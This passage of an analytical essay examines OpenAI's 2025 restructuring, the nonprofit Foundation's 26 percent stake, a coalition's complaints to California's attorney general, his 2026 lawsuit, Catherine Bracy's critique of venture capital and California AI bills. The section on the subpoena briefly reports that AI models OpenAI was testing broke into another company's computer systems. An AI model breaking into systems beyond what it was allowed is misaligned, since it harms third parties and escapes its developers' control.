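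The Foundation is therefore much better off with 26 percent if OpenAI does only moderately well, but it loses a great deal if OpenAI does extremely well. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates to model a case where OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that and the nonprofit most of it. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The scenario is speculative, but OpenAI introduced the caps for such cases. When it did so in 2019, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

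The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, from $500 billion to $5 trillion or more. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares or the full details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the stake and the warrant together match what the nonprofit gave up. Not For Private Gain thought a match unlikely. It also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth at times when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

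Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but no longer did with many strong competitors. He called the change a simpler structure rather than a sale. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage, since a right to distant profits cannot pay for grants today. But the Foundation has been slow to use those resources. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1 percent of its stake.

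Aguilar and Bracy wrote in their Fortune article that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Jennings did hire the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction, and one of her stated aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. But her announcement includes neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusions. Bonta's evidence of fair value was weaker. In clause 22 he relied on a representation by OpenAI, whose own payment was in question, that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view", and in clause 28 he stated that he was relying "solely" on what OpenAI had told him.

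### Monitoring the agreement in 2026

The same clauses gave the coalition a way to reopen the matter. Bonta had promised not to object, provided OpenAI had left out no important facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had withheld such facts, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him.

In the spring of 2026, the trial in Musk v. Altman made many of OpenAI's private messages and records public. On May 6, during the trial, the coalition wrote to Bonta. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition cited evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged governance structures by what they stood to gain personally, and that OpenAI had not properly accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. The coalition asked for an independent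 valuation before any share offering and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest.

Bracy's statement in the press release was mostly about OpenAI's conduct. She mentioned a criminal investigation in Florida over a fatal shooting, military contracts and OpenAI's efforts to weaken protections for children who use chatbots, then asked, "Does that sound like the behavior of a public-interest charity to you?" Her examples are relevant to whether OpenAI is following its mission, but they do not help establish what the assets were worth. Aguilar's complaint in the same release was more relevant to clause 22. He said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval.

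Later in May, the jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The verdict removed an obstacle to a share offering but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, so the coalition could keep using the evidence.

A week after the verdict, the coalition sent Bonta a complaint about Cerebras, a chip company that had agreed to sell OpenAI computing equipment. Cerebras listed Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a nonprofit's directors must approve a transaction in which one of them has a financial interest. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, obtain the documents and find out whether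 OpenAI had withheld details from him.

The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the agreement. The conflict of interest is clear enough to justify an investigation, but it does not prove that OpenAI overpaid, and directors without a stake may have approved the purchase properly. The coalition would also have to show that a rule for California nonprofits applies to a contract made by a Delaware company controlled by a nonprofit.

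In July the coalition turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates share offerings. Bracy and Aguilar explained why in Fortune on July 22. They wrote that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, and that investors might not realize the controlling owner must put its mission ahead of the share price. They also warned that a court or regulator could order OpenAI to transfer more shares to the Foundation. They wanted the commission to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had fully disclosed these risks.

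Turning to securities regulators was clever, because they have little interest in charitable trusts but care a great deal about whether investors know what they are buying. The argument was somewhat circular, since part of the legal risk that Aguilar and Bracy described was that their own campaign would succeed. Still, a company can have a duty to disclose a risk regardless of who creates it, and there were real unanswered questions about the valuation.

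### What the reviews found

Two reviews in the autumn checked OpenAI's compliance clause by clause or subject by subject. In September, Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments. It rated 5 as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting 8 others, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It considered 3 potentially breached: the mission-only rule on safety, the company's duty to give the Foundation staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It rated the other 4 as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI had not clearly broken any of the 20, but the public could not check many of them.

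The coalition published its report card in October, a year after the agreement. It judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control "but not the intent", because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also governed the company. It listed business links besides Cerebras, including Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, which was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's commercial partners.

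The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain rated clause 3, on the mission, as met. The two judgments are compatible because clause 3 protects the wording of the Foundation's certificate of incorporation as it stood at the restructuring, so earlier changes would not breach it.

Taylor's testimony in Musk v. Altman suggests that OpenAI sees the Foundation's role more narrowly than the coalition does. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", whereas the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for researchers to work at the company, but the agreement also made the Foundation responsible for overseeing them, and Taylor's description leaves that out.

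OpenAI has postponed its share offering. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, OpenAI ruled out an offering in 2026, citing safety (*OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, The National, 2026). By December 1, it was planning to go public in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, EconoTimes, 2026).

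OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered its September targets of $30 billion and at least $1.4 trillion because of weak investor interest. It had about $11 billion of the money by December 2, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). None of these reports attributes the IPO delay to the coalition, but the delay gives Bonta more time to order the valuation the coalition wants before the offering.

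### The subpoena and the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into another company's computer systems. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

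Since April 2025, the coalition had wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI, but he sued on different grounds. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants and relies on two state laws, neither of which is part of charitable trust law. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and misleading business practices generally. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning conditions that harm or endanger the community as a whole.

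According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

The suit does little to directly advance the claim to the charitable assets. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it would not produce a valuation or move shares to an independent charity. Because the Foundation is a defendant, it might even have to pay penalties out of charitable assets.

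The indirect effects could be more useful to the coalition. Bonta's lawyers can now seek documents and testimony through the court, which may show what the Safety and Security Committee knew and whether it acted. Evidence that the Foundation's directors had neglected safety would support a claim that they breached their duty to the mission. The agreement would not prevent such a claim, because clause 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

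Bonta may also have a separate inquiry open. Bracy and Aguilar reported in July that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. They did not say what the investigation concerned, but it probably wasn't the break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed only one day before their article came out. If it concerns the charitable assets, Bonta will need evidence about the 2025 exchange itself, because even serious failures of safety oversight would not show that 26 percent was too little.

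## Bracy's wider programme: venture capital and California AI law

Bracy complains that investors gained influence over OpenAI's technology after its makers had promised to protect it from them. In *World Eaters* she makes much the same complaint about the whole technology industry. She summed up the book for Hendrix as "it's not the technology. It's the capital", and argued that policymakers who focus on products start too late, because a company's investors have already influenced what it builds.

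### The argument of *World Eaters*

In *Venture capital is killing more value than it creates*, an interview from shortly before the book came out, Bracy told Adam that venture capital took its present form in the middle of the 20th century. Banks would not lend to companies that wanted to sell technologies developed during the Second World War, so a few financiers in Boston and later in Silicon Valley bought shares in those companies. A lender can only get back the loan with interest, but a shareholder can make many times the original investment, so a few great successes could pay for many failures. The returns followed a power law, with a handful of companies producing nearly all the gains.

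Bracy does not object to that. She told Hendrix that things went wrong sometime in the 1990s or 2000s, when funds stopped treating this pattern as a by-product of backing risky inventions and made it their goal. Because nobody can tell in advance which company will be the great success, they began pushing every company to try to become one.

A simplified, invented example shows why a fund would do this. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and owns 15 percent of each when it sells. To triple its money, the fund needs $300 million, so the companies must together be worth $2 billion. If all 20 became healthy companies worth $30 million each, the fund's stakes would bring in $90 million, and it would lose a tenth of its money. But a single company worth $2 billion would bring in the full $300 million, even if the other 19 failed completely.

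In Bracy's own example, which she gave Adam, a company could naturally be worth $500 million, but its investors want $5 billion. With a 15 percent stake, the fund would get $75 million at the lower value and $750 million at the higher one. On average, it gains from any gamble with a better than one-in-ten chance of reaching $5 billion, even if failure would make the company worthless. The fund has 19 other companies to fall back on, but the founder and employees have only this one, and the gamble could have an almost nine-in-ten chance of destroying it.

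This supports Bracy's claim that funds add risks that companies' businesses did not originally have. It does not establish her stronger claim that venture capital "is killing more value than it creates". If the odds are better than one in ten, the gamble also increases the average value of the companies, so the economy could gain despite the failures. The economy would lose overall only if funds often gambled at worse odds, or if the harm to everyone else were large enough.

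Bracy thinks both are true. She described a "casino mentality" to Adam, in which investors' fear of missing a jackpot drives many of their decisions. She also told Hendrix that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that only 12 or 15 companies founded each year can grow to the size that funds want, while thousands of funds look for them. If that is right, most of the companies under pressure to grow that large could never have done so.

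In the book's introduction, *An Excerpt from World Eaters*, Bracy also argues that venture capital has crowded out other ways to finance a young company, so founders with good ideas for smaller businesses either go without money or pretend to be building something enormous. She thinks this does particular damage in housing and clean energy, where companies need a lot of physical infrastructure and cannot grow like software companies. One entrepreneur told her that funds neglect solid medium-sized businesses because investors consider them "too beta" for "an alpha male industry".

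### The book's cases

LocalData made software that helped local governments manage property tax information, and it was profitable. According to Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of *World Eaters*, its investors ruined it by pushing it to expand into products for the real estate industry that never caught on. This case is the closest to the invented example, because a sound small company failed after investors pushed it to grow.

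Shef, which delivers meals that amateurs cook at home, illustrates how companies bend the law to grow. It tests the limits of rules requiring food for sale to be prepared in commercial-grade kitchens. This case is weaker evidence of harm, because whether the public is worse off depends on how much those rules protect customers.

The main labor case is Proposition 22. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many gig workers employees, and Uber, Lyft and similar companies responded with a ballot measure to exempt themselves. They spent about $200 million on it, a state record according to Bracy. She told Adam that the usual explanation, that employees cost more than contractors, is true but incomplete. In her account, the companies had presented themselves to investors as software platforms, and making their drivers employees would have made the companies look like taxi companies,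 which are worth much less. The two explanations are hard to separate, because higher labor costs would also have made the companies less valuable. But Bracy's accounts for why investors in particular would care about a driver's legal status.

Bracy told Adam that she had looked for cases in which the same technology entered the same market with different kinds of financing and affected people very differently. This is a good way to separate the influence of money from that of technology. But it relies on her choice of cases, and a collection of cases cannot show how venture capital affects the economy overall.

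Her own concessions make the stronger claim hard to sustain. She writes that venture capital has created "huge benefits for society", citing Genentech's mass production of human insulin, Google's search engine and Moderna's Covid vaccine, which she thinks likely saved millions of lives. She adds that such companies might not have found funding elsewhere. The social value of venture capital may therefore be as concentrated in a few companies as its profits are, and it would take very many failures like LocalData's to outweigh one vaccine.

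The more modest version of her argument is much more convincing. She told Adam that the economy needs venture capital but also "something else" for the 99 percent of new companies that will never be giants. Publishers Weekly called the book "a convincing call for change" and praised its "evenhanded analysis".

### Her remedies

Bracy most wants other investors to copy Bryce Roberts, who runs the fund Indie.vc. Roberts looks for good returns from the many companies that other venture capitalists ignore. Bracy told Hendrix that Roberts gives founders time to develop a product and find out how big their market is before they decide whether to seek conventional venture capital. He makes money either way, so he has no reason to force a company to grow. Bracy wants the government to give more investors incentives to work this way, partly because their results would show whether the method can compete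 with ordinary venture capital.

She puts the most hope in limited partners, the institutions and wealthy individuals whose money the funds invest. Many of them claim to care about the effects of their investments, she writes, but they leave the decisions to fund managers whose pay rewards the highest possible returns. If even some limited partners chose a different approach, managers would have to offer one.

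She would also require investors to hold their stakes for longer than the standard ten years, so that they care more about a company's long-term health. This would help companies that grow slowly, but it could increase the pressure for enormous successes. Tripling money in ten years is a return of about 11.6 percent a year. To earn the same rate over 15 years, the fund in the example would have to multiply its money by 5.2, and its companies would have to be worth about $3.5 billion in total instead of $2 billion. The rule would work best if limited partners accepted lower returns.

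Bracy supports antitrust enforcement but told Hendrix that it usually comes too late, when "the horse is out of the barn". She would like venture capitalists to bear some of the costs of the risks they create, but in April 2025 she did not think that was realistic in the next four years.

### How well the theory fits OpenAI

OpenAI is a poor example of a modest business that investors pushed into growing too fast. Bracy herself told Hendrix that it is naturally suited to venture capital. Its largest backers include Microsoft and SoftBank, which are very different from a fund that spreads $100 million across 20 start-ups. Microsoft invests its own money, so it has no limited partners to persuade. The technology also mattered more than Bracy's slogan suggests, because OpenAI turned to investors largely to pay for computing power.

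Her theory better explains what happened after the investors arrived. OpenAI's original profit caps limited the enormous returns that venture investors hope for, and the company removed the caps after investors pressed for a conventional business. Altman gave Bracy a version of the theory when she interviewed him for the book. By her account, he repeated a saying she attributed to the investor Charlie Munger, that if you know the incentives you can predict the outcome.

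In April 2025 Bracy told Hendrix that OpenAI's technology was "now fully influenced by the whims of investors". That was an exaggeration, since the nonprofit still had legal control, though OpenAI planned to end this. Her remedies for venture capital would have done little to stop that plan. The law on charitable assets gave her and the coalition a more direct way to challenge it, without having to change how investors behave.

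Bracy also expects the industry's attitude to workers to influence how companies use AI. She told Adam that *Blitzscaling*, a book co-written by the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, describes employees as "growth limiters" because companies have to pay them and follow labor laws. She thinks technology companies see AI as a way to run their own businesses and other people's with fewer workers, and considers it "no coincidence" that coding jobs were the first to go.

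### TechEquity's main bill, AB 1018

TechEquity spends most of its time on bills about how companies use AI, even though Bracy calls that sort of regulation "too far downstream". She saw little chance of the federal government taking on venture capital soon, whereas California's legislature was already considering AI bills every year.

The most important bill for TechEquity was AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In California, an outside group that proposes a bill or leads the campaign for it is called the bill's sponsor, and legislative analyses list it as the "source". The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) lists the Service Employees International Union California and TechEquity Action as the two sources. CalMatters links TechEquity Action to TechEquity in its database of state politics.

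The bill dealt with automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment in decisions about people. An employer might use one to rank job applicants, or a landlord to screen tenants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted the systems' growing use in employment, housing, education and health care, and concerns about their fairness.

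The version that reached the Senate in 2025 would have required developers to check their systems for bias and organizations using those systems to tell the people affected. Those people could have corrected the information used in a decision and appealed the decision. According to CalMatters (2025), developers who skipped the required assessment could have been fined up to $25,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025.

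Technology companies fought the bill hard in the Senate. Samantha Gordon, TechEquity's chief program officer, told CalMatters that she had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill. Bauer-Kahan had already exempted generative AI models and delayed an audit requirement to 2030. On September 12, 2025, she put the bill on hold until the following year. The pause was meant to allow more talks with interested groups and Governor Gavin Newsom's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the industry's objections.

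The bill came back in August 2026 in a much weaker form. The business group OCBC describes the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). Developers no longer had to assess their systems' impact or submit to outside audits, and mainly had to give customers instructions and technical information. Most of the rights to an explanation or an appeal now applied only when a decision went against someone, such as when a landlord rejected a tenant. OCBC called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, because businesses would have to comply with another set of rules and could face lawsuits. Hospitals also opposed it through a coalition.

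These amendments removed much of the bill's value. Gordon had said the year before, in a story that LAist republished, that the dispute was about whether these tools should face "basic scrutiny of testing and informing the public". The August version still required some disclosure but no testing. A tenant could have appealed a rejection, but a single case rarely shows whether software treats one group worse than another, and finding out requires testing it on many people.

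Even the weaker bill failed. CalMatters' *AB 1018* dates the bill's last action to August 30, 2026, when the Senate sent it to the final stage of debate. The legislature's two-year session ended the next day, and the California Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the bill as "Not Passed". TechEquity would now need a new bill and, because Newsom's final term is ending, would probably have to win over a different governor.

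### The workplace bills that became law

TechEquity did better with bills that unions sponsored. CalMatters' *TechEquity Collaborative* records the group's support for SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025. The 2026 bill passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, its author. Newsom signed it on September 30.

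Under SB 947, an employer may not rely only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state had such a ban. An employer that relies mainly on the system must notify the worker, have a person corroborate the result and, on request, describe the data it used about the worker. Employers also may not punish workers based on a system's prediction that they will exercise their legal rights.

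WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and argued that the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make it hard to follow. Vague standards could also be a problem for workers, because the law will not change much if a manager can corroborate a recommendation by glancing at it and agreeing.

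TechEquity also testified in hearings on AB 1883, which the same union federation sponsored and Newsom signed. Alajaji (2026) counted both laws among the year's "vital protections" in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. As passed, AB 1883 bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except to ensure safety. The California Farm Bureau objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill would severely restrict tools for safety and management and let employees sue.

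TechEquity's record in Sacramento is mixed. It supported two new laws, both sponsored by unions, but the bill it co-sponsored, AB 1018, failed. The two laws protect people at work, whereas AB 1018 would also have covered housing and health care. TechEquity backed other bills, including AB 2575, which protects health workers who override the advice of AI systems, and AB 1776, on violations of the Cartwright Act, California's antitrust law. The California Hospital Association opposed AB 2575.

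### Which harms Bracy puts first

Bracy treats the political power of technology investors as a danger in its own right. In April 2025 she told Hendrix that conflict between populism and a "tech oligarch class" would be one of the main themes of Donald Trump's second term, and that the populists seemed to be winning. That assessment has not held up well on AI. In September 2026, as WilmerHale notes, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington to endorse a policy that favors industry self-regulation.

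Bracy mostly emphasizes harms that people already experience, such as lost jobs, weaker labor rights and unfair decisions about who gets work or a home. TechEquity has the same priorities, and its posts on AI up to the spring of 2025 are largely about tenant screening, automated discrimination and privacy. Her May 2026 statement on OpenAI also focused on the company's current conduct.

In her interviews with Hendrix and Adam, Bracy did not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. She told Hendrix that she was "very concerned about the evolution of AI", but went on to talk about investors' influence over it. Her silence does not mean that she dismisses the risk, and her coalition has worked with people who take it very seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton. Some of what she wants would also help against it. For example, an independent OpenAI Foundation board could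 refuse to release a model it considered dangerous, whatever the danger.
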